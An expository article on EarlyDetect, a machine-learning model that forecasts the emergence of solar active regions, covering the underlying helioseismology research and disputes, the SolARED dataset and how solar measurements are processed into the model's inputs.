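# EarlyDetect, the COFFIES machine-learning model that forecasts the emergence of sunspot regions

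## Active regions and what was announced in August 2026

EarlyDetect is a machine-learning model that forecasts the emergence of active regions on the Sun. An active region is an area with a strong, concentrated magnetic field, where sunspots form and most large eruptions start. It emerges when its magnetic field rises from the interior to the visible surface. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), Princeton University and NASA's Ames Research Center developed the model, and NJIT and NASA announced it in August 2026. The model uses several days of measurements of sound waves and magnetic field at the surface to predict how bright the same patch of the Sun will be over the next 12 hours. A fall in the predicted brightness signals a new region. Many news reports called the model COFFIES, the name of a NASA-funded research centre that supported the work.

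### The surface and the zone beneath it

The Sun is a ball of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons and it conducts electricity. It has no solid surface. Its visible surface, the photosphere, is the layer from which most sunlight escapes into space. Directly below is the convection zone, the outermost layer of the interior, which is about 200,000 kilometres deep (NASA, 2023), a little under a third of the way to the centre. Further in, the plasma is too dense to circulate, and energy moves outward slowly as light that atoms repeatedly absorb and re-emit. A photon takes around 170,000 years to get through this region, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2020). In the convection zone, hot plasma carries heat upward, releases it at the surface, cools and sinks again. UCF's *Chapter 15 The Sun*, part of an online university textbook, compares the process to a pot of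 boiling oatmeal.

These flows drag magnetic field along with them because the plasma conducts electricity. The Sun's equator turns faster than its poles, according to NASA's *About COFFIES*, and the difference stretches and twists the field, while a slower north–south circulation carries it across the surface. The tachocline, a thin layer at the bottom of the convection zone, separates this uneven rotation from the nearly uniform rotation below. Physicists call the process a dynamo, and they do not yet understand well how it generates and renews the field. A complete simulation would have to cover everything from the full depth of the convection zone down to magnetic elements 100 kilometres across, over times from seconds to centuries, which is far beyond any supercomputer. The dynamo causes the number of sunspots to rise and fall roughly every 11 years, and the present cycle, the 25th on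 record, began in 2019, as NASA notes.

Some of the Sun's magnetic field rises through the convection zone and breaks through the photosphere, forming active regions where it is strong. According to NJIT, a region begins to emerge over several hours and takes one to several days to develop fully. In the most intense patches, the field holds back the convection that brings up heat, so the surface there cools. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Sunspots/Solar Cycle* puts the temperature of a sunspot at about 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit (3,900 °C) and that of the surrounding photosphere at about 10,000 (5,500 °C). A sunspot looks dark only in contrast to its hotter surroundings.

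An active region is a whole magnetic area of the Sun, though the term is often used interchangeably with "sunspot". Sunspots are the dark, cool places at its center. The region also includes the bright patches around them and, higher up, hot loops of plasma that shine in ultraviolet light and X-rays.

### Flares and coronal mass ejections

Active regions interest forecasters because some of them release energy stored in their magnetic fields. Motions in the Sun's interior keep twisting the field until it snaps into a new arrangement, a process physicists call magnetic reconnection. NASA's *Solar Flares FAQs* compares it to the sudden release of a twisted rubber band. The energy can come out in two main forms.

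A solar flare is a burst of light at almost every wavelength from radio to X-rays, and it lasts from minutes to hours. Its light reaches Earth in about eight minutes, so nobody on Earth can see a flare before its radiation arrives. Scientists grade flares by strength as B, C, M or X, with X the strongest. A flare of about M5 or stronger can disturb the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of Earth's atmosphere, enough to black out high-frequency radio for minutes or, at worst, hours.

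A coronal mass ejection is a giant cloud of plasma and magnetic field that the Sun throws into space. Because it consists of matter, it travels far more slowly than light, and it affects planets differently than a flare does. Flares and coronal mass ejections often occur together, and the strongest flares almost always come with an ejection, but either can occur alone. Eruptions can also accelerate charged particles to high energies, endangering astronauts and spacecraft.

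One active region can erupt many times. Region AR4366 came into view from Earth at the beginning of February 2026 and produced intense flares for nearly two weeks. Many other regions never produce a major eruption. According to NASA, nobody can yet predict when a specific flare will occur, but the formation of an active region makes one more likely. An emergence forecast predicts the formation of such a region.

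### What the instrument measures, and what "visible" means

All of EarlyDetect's data come from the Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (SDO/HMI) on NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, a spacecraft that watches the Sun continuously. The instrument observes a narrow absorption line that iron atoms in the photosphere produce in the red part of the Sun's spectrum. The light in and around that line yields three kinds of map, which Kasapis, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *SolARED*, used to build the public dataset behind the model.

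The simplest is continuum intensity, the brightness of the surface in ordinary light. It falls where a sunspot forms.

Another kind of map shows the magnetic field, which splits the iron line into components with different polarisation. The size of the effect gives the field's strength along the line of sight. Adding up the field over an area of the surface gives the magnetic flux through that area.

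The remaining measurement is the velocity of the surface. The line shifts slightly to the blue where plasma moves towards the spacecraft and to the red where it moves away. The instrument maps this velocity every 45 seconds, often enough to record the surface rising and falling as sound waves reach it from the interior. The strength of that motion in a given band of frequencies is the acoustic power. Helioseismology, the study of the Sun's interior through its sound waves, relies on measurements like these because light from below the photosphere does not escape.

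EarlyDetect takes acoustic power and magnetic field as inputs and forecasts continuum intensity. The claim that it detects regions before they are "visible" therefore refers to a drop in brightness, not to an observer seeing a dark spot on an image. A region counts as visible when the continuum intensity of its patch begins to fall faster than a set rate and goes on falling for several hours.

The warning time is counted back from the region's drop in brightness, not from its first magnetic trace. In the January 2026 preprint of the study, *Forecasting Continuum Intensity for Solar Active Region Emergence Prediction using Transformers*, Tirona, Patil and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that magnetic flux is known to emerge before the brightness drops, and they leave forecasting that flux to future work as a harder and more valuable task. A magnetic map can therefore begin to show a region while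 the photosphere still looks undisturbed in ordinary light. Because the model's inputs include magnetic maps, some of its advance notice may come from field that has already reached the surface. The rest would have to come from the sound waves. Region AR11158 offers some support for that, since NJIT's description of an animation of its emergence has acoustic power dropping first, followed by changes in brightness and magnetic field.

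### The announcements of August 2026

The study appeared on 14 August 2026 in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Machine Learning and Computation*. NASA (2026) published its announcement the same day, under a headline about "storm-causing active regions", and said the model can predict emergence up to 12 hours ahead. NJIT's announcement gives an average of 9.24 hours for the best version of the model, whereas the preprint reported 4.73 hours. The 12-hour figure matches the length of each forecast and is not an average result.

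The corresponding author is Jonas Tirona, an NJIT computer science undergraduate who had joined the project the year before the study came out and was about to enter the final year of the degree. Mengjia Xu, an assistant professor of data science at NJIT, is the principal investigator, and Alexander Kosovichev, a solar physicist at NJIT who is also affiliated with NASA Ames, is co-principal investigator. The other five of the preprint's eight authors are Sarang Patil, Eren Dogan and John Stefan at NJIT, Spiridon Kasapis at Princeton and Irina Kitiashvili at NASA Ames. Kasapis, Kitiashvili, Kosovichev and Stefan had built an earlier forecasting network for the same problem, and most of the group also prepared the SolARED dataset.

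According to Kosovichev, the main difficulty is that a region begins to develop where nobody can observe its magnetic structure directly. The team therefore looks for very small changes in the magnetic field and sound waves at the surface, which he compares to "detecting a slight change in rhythm within a very noisy orchestra." The model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models such as ChatGPT, but it processes hourly series of solar measurements instead of text.

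EarlyDetect was among the first projects that NJIT's Grace Hopper AI Research Institute funded after its launch in 2025. In the preprint's acknowledgements, Tirona and colleagues also thank a NASA programme that expands computing for machine learning, and list six NASA grants. NJIT names COFFIES as one of the NASA funding sources.

### COFFIES is a research centre

COFFIES (Consequences Of Fields and Flows in the Interior and Exterior of the Sun) is a NASA-funded collaboration hosted by Stanford University and led by Stanford's J. Todd Hoeksema. It is a DRIVE (Diversify, Realize, Integrate, Venture, Educate) Science Center, and Stanford says it is one of three in solar and space physics to have reached the programme's second phase. Its long-term aim is to develop a physical model of solar activity, based on measurements, that can forecast the Sun's cycles and the variation of its magnetic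 field.

The centre's members work on four questions: what drives the large-scale flows of plasma, how those flows interact with magnetic field to produce cycles of varying strength, what causes active regions to emerge when and where they do, and what studying other stars can reveal about the Sun. EarlyDetect is relevant to the third question, but its contribution is practical, because forecasting when a region will emerge does not by itself explain why it emerges.

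NASA names 13 contributing institutions, including the National Solar Observatory, Lockheed Martin's solar laboratory and several universities. COFFIES lists 14 funded institutions, a slightly different set. The team behind EarlyDetect only partly overlaps with the centre, since NJIT and NASA Ames are on both lists but Princeton is on neither.

EarlyDetect is only one of the COFFIES centre's projects. In July 2026 NASA (2026) reported a COFFIES result on why the tachocline, at the base of the convection zone, is so thin, which is a problem of basic physics. The centre also helped to fund a project led by Mausumi Dikpati of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. According to UCAR's *New research takes first step toward advance warnings of space weather*, her team hopes to forecast weeks ahead when large, flare-producing regions are likely to emerge. That research is separate from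 EarlyDetect and concerns a much longer timescale.

The names are easy to confuse because NASA's headline and summary credit a COFFIES team without naming the model. Tyler August (2026) then wrote in *Machine Learning COFFIES “Hears” Sunspots Before We Can See Them*, on the technology site Hackaday, that NASA had built "a machine learning module called COFFIES". Starlust's *NASA’s AI can spot storm-making regions on the Sun* first describes COFFIES as the researchers' organisation but later refers to "the COFFIES model". In the preprint, EarlyDetect is one of four Transformer variants that the team compared. It was modified to favour early forecasts and has no added filtering layer.

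### A forecast of emergence, not of eruption

A more serious confusion is about what the model predicts. Tognetti (2026), in Universe Today, has the name right, but the headline refers to "Hidden Solar Storm Signs 9 Hours Early". The summary of a Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект навчився виявляти ознаки сонячних штормів за 9 годин до появи*, goes further and describes the model as giving nine hours' warning of bad space weather.

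EarlyDetect forecasts the emergence of a region, not whether it will erupt. Its output is a curve of surface brightness, with no flare probability, flare class or eruption time. For a storm to follow at Earth, the new region would have to erupt, and the eruption would have to affect Earth. The model's output does not indicate how likely either step is. NJIT made the same distinction in its announcement, noting that many active regions never produce major eruptions.

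In the announcement, Tirona suggests that early warning could let satellite and power-grid companies prepare for solar storms. This is a hope about what others might build on the forecast, since a grid operator needs to know about a storm and EarlyDetect only identifies a place where one might originate. Tirona also says the model is not ready for real-time use. The team trained it on known emergence events, it still produces some false alarms and late predictions, and the researchers want to test it on many more regions.

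## How a rising magnetic field changes the Sun's sound waves

EarlyDetect takes acoustic power as an input because a rising magnetic field may disturb the Sun's sound waves before the field reaches the surface. Since the 1990s, solar physicists have investigated whether a rising field changes the time sound takes to cross the deep interior, or weakens the waves at the surface above it. Most of the evidence and most of the dispute concern travel times, but EarlyDetect uses only the strength of the waves.

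### Where the waves come from

Turbulent convection produces the Sun's sound waves. According to *Photospheric and Subphotospheric Dynamics of Emerging Magnetic Flux* (2009), they travel deep into the interior and return to the surface. They turn back because the plasma gets hotter with depth and sound moves faster in hotter gas. The lower part of a slanting wave travels faster than the upper part, so the wave bends until it heads upwards again. Near the photosphere, the density drops so steeply that most waves reflect back downwards. Waves that fit the space between the two turning points reinforce themselves and form standing patterns. Physicists call these p-modes because pressure pushes the displaced gas back.

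The p-modes are strongest at about 3 millihertz (mHz), where one oscillation takes about five and a half minutes. Waves above about 5 mHz cannot build up because they pass through the reflecting layer and escape into the atmosphere. Lower-frequency waves reflect further down, beneath the shallow layer where convection is most violent, so convection drives them weakly and little of their motion reaches the surface. The small convection cells at the surface also last only minutes, so they drive waves most strongly at periods of a few minutes. Stefan and Kosovichev (2022), in *Exploring the Connection between Helioseismic Travel Time Anomalies and the Emergence*, discard everything above 5 mHz, where the waves escape, and everything below 2 mHz, where the motion of the convection itself obscures them.

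### How a magnetic field alters travel time

To time the waves, researchers compare the surface velocity at two places. If the velocities are v₁(t) and v₂(t), they calculate

C(τ) = ∫ v₁(t) v₂(t + τ) dt

for many delays τ. This quantity, the cross-covariance, shows a burst of signal when τ matches the time that sound needs to get from one place to the other. One pair of points gives a very noisy answer, so researchers average over many pairs and several hours. They can also choose the depth, since waves whose pattern moves faster across the surface go deeper before they turn.

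If the wave speed c changes by a small amount δc along the path, the travel time changes by roughly

δτ ≈ −∫ (δc / c²) ds,

where s is distance along the path. Faster waves arrive early. Flows have a different effect, because they help waves that travel with them and delay waves that travel against them. The average of the two directions mainly reflects wave speed, and the difference between them mainly reflects flow.

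A magnetic field stiffens the plasma, which makes sound waves faster, but it can also leave the gas cooler, which makes them slower, and it can set plasma moving as it rises. Stefan and Kosovichev describe 2016 simulations by Felipe and colleagues that separated the magnetic and thermal effects of a sunspot. The field at normal temperatures shifted travel times only weakly, while cool gas without the field shifted them more, and its effect persisted to greater depth. Surprisingly, the cool gas shortened the travel times, probably because cooling also changes the cut-off frequency, which determines where the waves reflect.

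### The 2011 detection

The best-known claim to have detected a sunspot region before it emerged came from Stathis Ilonidis, Junwei Zhao and EarlyDetect's Alexander Kosovichev, all then at Stanford. In *Detection of Emerging Sunspot Regions in the Solar Interior* (2011), they reported travel-time anomalies of 12 to 16 seconds as deep as 65,000 kilometres. The waves take about an hour to travel down and back, according to Physics World's *Early-warning system for sunspots*, so the change is less than half a per cent. The team found these anomalies in four emerging regions and nothing comparable in nine quiet ones. Ilonidis told the magazine that only a much larger sample would show whether the method could predict emergence.

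In *Helioseismic Detection of Emerging Magnetic Flux*, Ilonidis, Zhao and Kosovichev (2012) separated the signal from the noise using waves that turn between 42,000 and 75,000 kilometres below the surface. They drew a ring on the surface around each target, divided it into arcs, averaged the motion within each arc and compared opposite arcs. Combining 20 arrangements of arcs and 31 depths raised the signal-to-noise ratio for region AR 10488 to 4.9. The largest shift there was 16.3 seconds, against a typical noise of 3.3 seconds in the quiet regions. The largest shift in a second region, AR 8164, was 14.0 seconds.

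The result depended heavily on the filter that selected the waves. With a conventional filter, the shift for AR 10488 fell from 16.2 to 7.4 seconds, while the noise fell only from 3.4 to 2.9. The team took this as a reason to prefer their own filter, and it may be a good one. But they judged the filters partly by the signal in AR 10488. Choosing settings that strengthen a region's signal and then counting that region as a detection tends to overstate how well a method works.

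Ilonidis and colleagues counted the claimed notice of one to two days up to the moment when magnetic flux at the surface was growing fastest, about a day after each region began to emerge. The anomaly under AR 10488 began to develop 10 hours before the start of emergence, and the one under AR 8164 appeared five hours before. Each map needs eight hours of data centred on its stated time, so a forecaster would have had to wait four hours longer for it. That leaves about six hours' notice for AR 10488 and one for AR 8164.

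### Why Braun doubted it

Douglas Braun of NorthWest Research Associates checked the same four regions with another technique, helioseismic holography. This technique uses the motion of the Sun's surface to reconstruct the waves converging on and leaving a point below it, then compares their timing. Braun (2012), in *Comment on "Detection of Emerging Sunspot Regions in the Solar Interior"*, found no decreases of 12 to 16 seconds at any of the expected places or depths. The noise in his maps was about 2 seconds, so shifts of that size should have stood out. He also tried the Stanford team's 20 arrangements of arcs, but they did not improve the signal.

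Braun's other objection was theoretical. Simulations of rising magnetic tubes predicted shifts of about 1 second from flows, and only a tenth to a hundredth of a second from the field or from temperature. The Stanford team knew of this mismatch and acknowledged that they could not explain what physically caused their signal. Braun did not claim to have repeated their procedure and drew no conclusion about whether others could reproduce it. He proposed blind tests with real and simulated data.

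Ilonidis, Zhao and Kosovichev replied that the disagreement probably came from differences in filtering and measurement, as Stefan and Kosovichev recount. Braun then tested that explanation in *Helioseismic Holography of an Artificial Submerged Sound Speed Perturbation* (2012), using a simulation with a patch at a depth of 50,000 kilometres in which sound travelled up to 5 per cent more slowly. A rough calculation predicted a delay of 23 seconds, and holography measured one of 15 to 20 seconds at the right position. Switching to a filter like the Stanford team's made little difference, but dividing the ring into six arcs instead of four quadrants weakened the signal by about a quarter.

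This test makes it hard to argue that holography cannot detect disturbances that deep. It is weaker evidence about real active regions, because the simulation contained no magnetic fields or flows, and Braun acknowledged that the choice of method might affect the results differently for an unfamiliar kind of disturbance. He also thought the 2011 signals might be noise. A review from the same year, *The Current State-Of-The-Art In Active Region Seismology* (2012), left the cause of the discrepancy open.

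Later work gave the detection some support. Stefan and Kosovichev report that Kholikov found reductions of 10 to 15 seconds at similar depths in 2013, and that Toriumi and colleagues found reductions at much shallower depths. *Local Helioseismology of Emerging Active Regions* (2016) reports a deep signal on 19 April 2013, before the emergence of AR 11726, one of EarlyDetect's five test regions. *Analysis of Time-Distance Helioseismology for Detection of Emerging Active Regions* (2020) applied a modified version of the original method to five regions and to quiet areas, and proposed criteria for telling true detections from false ones. The method's repeated success is evidence that the signal is more than a one-off, but it does not explain why holography failed to find it.

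### Emerging regions against matched controls

Studying a few chosen regions cannot show how often a similar signal appears where nothing emerges. Leka, Birch, Barnes, Braun and colleagues addressed this in a series of three papers using a much larger sample. *Helioseismology of Pre-Emerging Active Regions I* (2013) describes how they selected it. They chose 107 places where a region emerged between 2001 and 2007 and 107 where none did, and matched the two groups by date and position on the Sun's disc. For each place they analysed about 28 hours of data from GONG, a worldwide network of ground-based solar telescopes. They defined the time of emergence as the point when magnetic flux had completed 10 per cent of its total rise within a three-day window.

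In *Helioseismology of Pre-Emerging Active Regions II* (2013), Birch, Braun and colleagues compared the averages of the two groups for waves that turn between 1,400 and 23,300 kilometres down. Before emergence, the mean travel time was shorter by a few tenths of a second. The noise in a single smoothed map was about 0.9 seconds, so the difference appears only when many regions are averaged. They also found hints of plasma converging on the site at about 15 metres per second, and they ruled out faster widespread flows in the top 20,000 kilometres during the day before emergence. Some models of rising magnetic tubes predict flows of about 100 metres per second.

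These results make the 2011 detection harder to understand, though they do not directly contradict it, because it concerned layers two or three times as deep. If a rising structure shifts travel times by more than 10 seconds at a depth of 60,000 kilometres, something must explain why its effect almost disappears as it rises. Birch and colleagues could not reconcile the two findings.

Supergranules may explain even the weak average signal. These broad convection cells cover the Sun's surface and last a day or two, and magnetic field collects along their edges. If active regions tend to emerge at those edges, flows from neighbouring cells would look like plasma converging on the site. The signal would then reflect where regions emerge, with no contribution from the rising field. In 11 cases where regions grew quickly in areas almost free of magnetic field, the difference in mean travel time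 disappeared, but part of the flow pattern remained.

In *Helioseismology of Pre-Emerging Active Regions III*, Barnes, Birch and colleagues (2013) tested which measurements best distinguished sites where active regions later emerged from quiet control sites. They rated each measurement with the Peirce skill score, which is the share of emerging regions correctly identified minus the share of quiet regions wrongly flagged. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The magnetic field already at the surface scored highest at every time they tested.

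| Hours before emergence | Surface magnetic field | Best sound-wave measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 19.2 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 13.9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 8.5 | 0.41 | none above 0.27 |
| 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The cut-off of 0.27 is roughly the best score that chance alone would produce among so many measurements. The comparison that put the surface field ahead may be flawed, because Barnes and colleagues excluded strong fields from the control group but not from the emerging one. Active regions also tend to appear where earlier ones have been, so field left over from an earlier region could mark a likely site without being connected to the new region.

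Barnes and colleagues tested whether the sound waves added information beyond the surface magnetic field by picking 65 places from each group so that the surface fields matched. The score for mean travel time fell, which suggests that the surface field had produced part of it, but some of the flow measurements kept their scores. Seventeen measurements scored at least 0.27, where chance would give about 11. An excess that large would arise by chance roughly 2 per cent of the time. They concluded that a real precursor exists for at least a day before emergence, but no measurement could clearly identify an individual region. Their analysis also treated the two groups as equally likely, whereas a working forecast would have to find the rare places where a region is about to emerge among a far larger number where none is.

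Stefan and Kosovichev looked again at the deep layers, using 46 large regions from the last solar cycle. They compared changes in travel time with changes in the surface field and looked for the delay at which the two series matched best. In their best setting, the acoustic change came first in 36 regions, compared with about 23 expected by chance, and the median lead across the whole sample was 16 hours. That is encouraging, but 36 was the highest count among ten combinations of settings, and the correlations were very weak, averaging about 0.05 even where the field became strong. Regions whose flux grew faster tended to show the signal earlier, but by the paper's estimate, chance could produce that relationship about one time in six.

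A forecaster could not use this delay, because calculating it requires magnetic measurements taken after emergence. The same study tested an index that needs only the current travel-time map, but it did poorly. According to the paper's discussion section, the index peaked before emergence in only 28 of the 46 regions. In the abstract, 28 is the number of regions where it peaked between 24 and 48 hours before emergence, so the true figure for that range is unclear.

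### A fall in acoustic power

The other precursor is closer to what EarlyDetect uses. Thomas Hartlep and colleagues simulated sound waves passing through patches below the surface where sound travelled at a different speed than in the surroundings. In *Signatures of emerging subsurface structures in the sun* (2009), the patches lay 20,000 kilometres down and slowed sound by up to 10 per cent, and the acoustic power at the surface above them changed. *Signatures of Emerging Subsurface Structures in Acoustic Power Maps* (2010) reports that slower sound reduces the power and faster sound raises it, most strongly between 2 and 4 mHz. Stefan and Kosovichev report that the largest reduction was 35 per cent.

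Hartlep and colleagues then looked at AR 10488, the region at the centre of the travel-time dispute. Power between 3 and 4 mHz fell before significant magnetic field appeared at the surface, as expected if a hidden patch were slowing the sound. But this was one region, and the simulated patches were very strong. Braun's 5 per cent patch was expected to delay waves by 23 seconds, whereas models of rising tubes predict a delay of at most about a tenth of a second from field or temperature. By proportion, a tenth of a second corresponds to a change in wave speed of about 0.02 per cent. A real structure would have to be far stronger than those models allow, or affect the waves in some other way, to produce the drop that Hartlep's team simulated.

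The two precursors are also hard to reconcile, because a fall in power suggests slower sound under the region, while the shorter travel times reported in 2011 most simply suggest faster sound. The thermal effect that Felipe and colleagues found might help explain this, since cool gas shortened travel times in the sunspot they studied. But that effect depends on waves reflecting near the surface, so it may not apply 60,000 kilometres down.

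Another kind of wave, the f-mode, may also strengthen before a region emerges. It is a surface ripple with gravity as its restoring force, like a wave on deep water. Singh, Raichur and Brandenburg (2016), in *High-wavenumber solar f-mode strengthening prior to active region formation*, studied six isolated regions and found that f-mode ripples about 3,000 kilometres across strengthened one to two days before emergence, when magnetic maps showed almost nothing. Waidele, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *On Strengthening of the Solar f-mode Prior to Active Region Emergence*, repeated the analysis with an independent method. They found a similar rise one to three days before emergence in four of the six regions and a less significant one in the other two.

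Korpi-Lagg and colleagues analysed the same regions in 2022 with extra calibration steps and found no significant rise. Kasapis, Kitiashvili and colleagues suggest in *Solar Active Regions Emergence Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2024) that the limited sensitivity and resolution of SDO/HMI could explain this result. The original rise could equally have been partly a calibration effect. The evidence comes from six regions and the analyses conflict, so the f-mode is not yet a dependable precursor.

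If the rise in f-mode power is real, wave power may not simply fall. The frequency of an f-mode of wavelength λ is √(2πg/λ)/2π, where g is the Sun's surface gravity, about 274 metres per second squared. An f-mode with a wavelength of 3,000 kilometres therefore has a frequency of 3.8 mHz, inside the band where Hartlep's team saw a fall. EarlyDetect's input adds up all the motion in each frequency band, so it cannot separate a rise in the f-mode from a fall in the p-modes.

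### Buried field or field that has already arrived

Magnetic fields at the surface also weaken sound waves. Inside sunspots, they absorb the waves, reduce the emission of new ones and suppress local motion. Ilonidis and Zhao measured these three effects separately in 2011. A fall in acoustic power could therefore come from a magnetic field that is still rising or from the first weak field to reach the surface.

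AR 10488 shows how difficult it is to tell the two apart. Birch and colleagues compared the competing studies using a single definition of emergence, which put the start at 11:11 on 26 October 2003. Hartlep's team had reported a fall in power centred about two hours earlier, and had also reported that the first field began to appear at about that time. Birch and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably related to this weak field. The original statement that power fell before *significant* field appeared can still be correct, but it does not show that anything below the surface had affected the waves.

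Magnetic flux can be present at the surface even when a magnetic map shows no clear sign of it. Barnes and colleagues raised the possibility that small amounts of flux reach the surface more than a day before the main emergence, too weak to distinguish from noise in any one map and visible only in the average of many. Their maps came from MDI, the predecessor of SDO/HMI. A better instrument would detect weaker flux but would still have a detection limit. In NJIT's animation of AR11158, acoustic power drops first, but undetected flux could already have been at the surface. Each power measurement for the model also covers eight hours, which makes the order of events harder to determine.

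In *Prediction of Magnetic Flux Evolution During Solar Active Region Emergence*, Dogan (2026) and several members of the EarlyDetect team tried to predict magnetic flux from acoustic power and continuum intensity alone. The better network anticipated the rise in flux by 3 to 10 hours in five test regions, so the sound waves and brightness together evidently contain some advance information about the field. However, the study counts emergence from when flux has grown faster than a set rate for four hours, so weaker field could have appeared earlier and affected the waves. The paper also notes that the group's earlier networks forecast darkening when flux had reached 4 to 9.6 per cent of its eventual maximum.

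A stronger test would compare acoustic power in emerging and quiet places with the same surface field, as Barnes and colleagues did for travel times. If power still fell only where a region later emerged, a buried cause would become much more likely. If the difference disappeared, the acoustic input could still help a forecast by revealing field too weak to see clearly in a single magnetic map. The warning time could then be no longer than the time between the arrival of the first weak field and the darkening of the surface.

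## How solar images become the model's input

For each small square of the Sun's surface, EarlyDetect takes in five numbers per hour rather than the solar images themselves. Four are the acoustic power in different frequency bands, and the fifth is the amount of magnetic field. Kasapis and colleagues calculated these numbers, and the brightness that the model has to forecast, for the SolARED dataset. The choices they made in these calculations limit what a network can learn from the data.

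### Choosing and following the regions

*A Machine Learning Ready Dataset of Acoustic Power Maps*, a 2023 poster by Kasapis, Kitiashvili and colleagues, presented the group's first version of the dataset, which drew on 9 terabytes of SDO/HMI data about 61 active regions. SolARED has 50 regions. Each SolARED region had to emerge between March 2010 and June 2023, within 30 degrees of longitude of the north-south line through the middle of the Sun's disc. It also had to last more than four days and reach an area of 200 millionths of the solar hemisphere, slightly more than the whole surface of the Earth. The longitude limit excludes regions that emerge near the edge of the disc, where the slanting view distorts the measurements. The dataset therefore has no small or short-lived regions, and a region emerged in every patch it contains.

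For each region, the team followed a patch of the Sun's surface for ten days as the Sun's rotation carried it across the disc. Each patch measured 30.66 by 30.66 degrees, or about 370,000 kilometres on each side. The team centred it on the developed region's position in the records of NOAA, the US agency that numbers active regions. They remapped the images into squares of 512 by 512 pixels to correct for the Sun's curvature.

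### From velocity images to acoustic power

The team calculated each hourly value of acoustic power from 640 consecutive velocity images, taken 45 seconds apart over eight hours. They then moved the eight-hour window forward by one hour and repeated the calculation, so successive values share seven hours of data.

They began by subtracting each image V from the next:

ΔV(i) = V(i + 1) − V(i)

Subtracting each velocity image from the next, taken 45 seconds later, removes slow changes such as the effect of the Sun's rotation, because they barely alter the velocity in that time. The subtraction multiplies the power at frequency ν by 4 sin²(πνΔt), where Δt is 45 seconds. For a variation with a one-day period, this factor is about one hundred-thousandth. It is about 0.5 at 2.5 mHz and 2 at 5.5 mHz, so the subtraction also strengthens the higher bands relative to the lower ones. This doesn't matter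 if the bands are later scaled separately.

A Fourier transform then separates the motion at each pixel into its frequencies. The power at frequency ν is

P(ν) = (Δt² / T) |F(ν)|²,

where F is the Fourier transform of the differences and T is 28,800 seconds, or eight hours. The team added up this power within four bands: 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6 mHz. The lowest covers oscillations that take between about five and a half and eight minutes, and the highest covers those of about three minutes. The Sun's strongest sound waves lie on the border between the two lowest bands, and the 5–6 mHz band mostly records escaping waves.

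Each power value is labeled with the midpoint of the eight hours it covers, as Kasapis and colleagues explain in the paper on their earlier forecasting networks. The travel-time maps of Ilonidis and colleagues are labeled the same way. In a test on old data, the model therefore has velocity measurements taken up to four hours after the nominal time of its forecast.

The magnetic data require less processing because one map per hour is enough. SolARED stores the unsigned flux, which counts both magnetic polarities as positive. An active region contains both polarities, and they would largely cancel when averaged if they kept their signs.

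### Eighty-one tiles

The team divided each map into a grid of 9 by 9 tiles and averaged the values in each tile. A tile is about 3.4 degrees, or 41,000 kilometres, across, which is more than three times the Earth's diameter. It contains about 57 by 57 pixels. The SolARED paper gives 59 by 59, but nine tiles of that width would not fit into 512 pixels. For a single region, this reduces about 5 billion velocity readings to 78,000 values of acoustic power.

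In *Predicting the Emergence of Solar Active Regions Using Machine Learning*, Kasapis, Kitiashvili and colleagues (2024) chose the grid size for convenience, so that the central tile would usually fall on the centre of the developed region. They note that a finer grid might improve the forecasts.

Averaging over a tile reduces noise but also weakens the signal from a new region. The regions in SolARED had a median area of 30 millionths of the hemisphere when NOAA first recorded them, or about 5 per cent of a tile. Even a completely black area of that size would lower the tile's average brightness by only about 5 per cent. Averaging also discards shape, so one compact spot and many small scattered ones can produce the same value.

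EarlyDetect processes each tile separately, without information from the tiles around it. New magnetic structures often drift between tiles as a region spreads, and the model can't distinguish field that has moved to a neighbouring tile from field that has faded. Tirona and colleagues suggest using neighbouring tiles in a future model, though this may not be easy. For *SuryaBench*, a collection of solar data for testing machine-learning models, Roy, Hegde and colleagues (2025) tried two networks that analyse space and time together on the same 50 regions. These networks had a typical error of about 0.39, compared with 0.12 for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a series step by step.

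### Correcting for position on the disc

A patch of quiet Sun changes in appearance as it crosses the disc. It looks darker near the edge, and the instrument picks up less of its vertical motion because that motion no longer points towards the spacecraft. To remove these effects, the team used the top and bottom tiles in each column of the grid as samples of quiet Sun at the same longitude. If P(i) is the value in row i and N = 9 is the number of rows, the corrected value is

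P(i) − [(i/N) P(1) + (1 − i/N) P(N)].

In the central row, this subtracts roughly the average of the top and bottom tiles. In the other rows, the published formula looks wrong, because it gives more weight to the more distant of the two tiles and doesn't reduce the top and bottom rows to zero, although the paper says it should. The two weights may have been swapped in print. This error would make little difference in the central row, where the weights are 5/9 and 4/9.

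The correction uses up the top and bottom rows, which leaves 63 usable tiles. It also assumes that both rows are quiet, but Kasapis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tiles may contain magnetic activity. If a sunspot darkened the top tile of a column, the central tile below it would seem to brighten by about half as much.

### Scaling from 0 to 1

After the correction, quiet Sun is close to zero for every quantity, but the ranges are very different. Roy and colleagues give −17,000 to 4,000 for continuum intensity and −140 to 530 for magnetic flux, while acoustic power runs to tens of millions in both directions. To make the inputs comparable, Tirona and colleagues rescaled them with

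X′ = (X − X_min) / (X_max − X_min),

which turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1. If brightness is scaled in the same way over the range that Roy and colleagues give, a quiet tile comes out at about 0.81, and a fall of 2,100 units lowers it by 0.1.

The minimum and maximum should come only from the regions used for training. Otherwise, the model receives information about the test regions in advance, a problem known as data leakage. The EarlyDetect preprint describes the two values as "global extremes computed over all tiles and observation periods" and does not say whether this includes the test regions. In the later study of magnetic flux, Dogan and colleagues took the extremes from the training regions alone to prevent leakage.

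If the scaling included the test regions, AR 11726 could well have set the scale, because it was the largest region the group had tracked. The effect on the results would probably be small, since rescaling stretches or squeezes a curve but keeps its rises and falls in the same order. But a live forecaster could not know the extreme values of regions that had not yet emerged.

### SolARED and its portal

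Kasapis and colleagues offer the dataset on a website hosted by NJIT. Visitors can choose a region, click on a tile and see how its brightness, magnetic flux and acoustic power changed over the ten days. The site also plots how fast the brightness and flux were changing, and visitors can set the thresholds that define emergence. They can download the series for one tile or all 81.

In NJIT's announcement, Mengjia Xu calls SolARED the first public dataset for active region emergence. Data on the same 50 regions had been available since August 2025 in SuryaBench, which Kasapis co-wrote.

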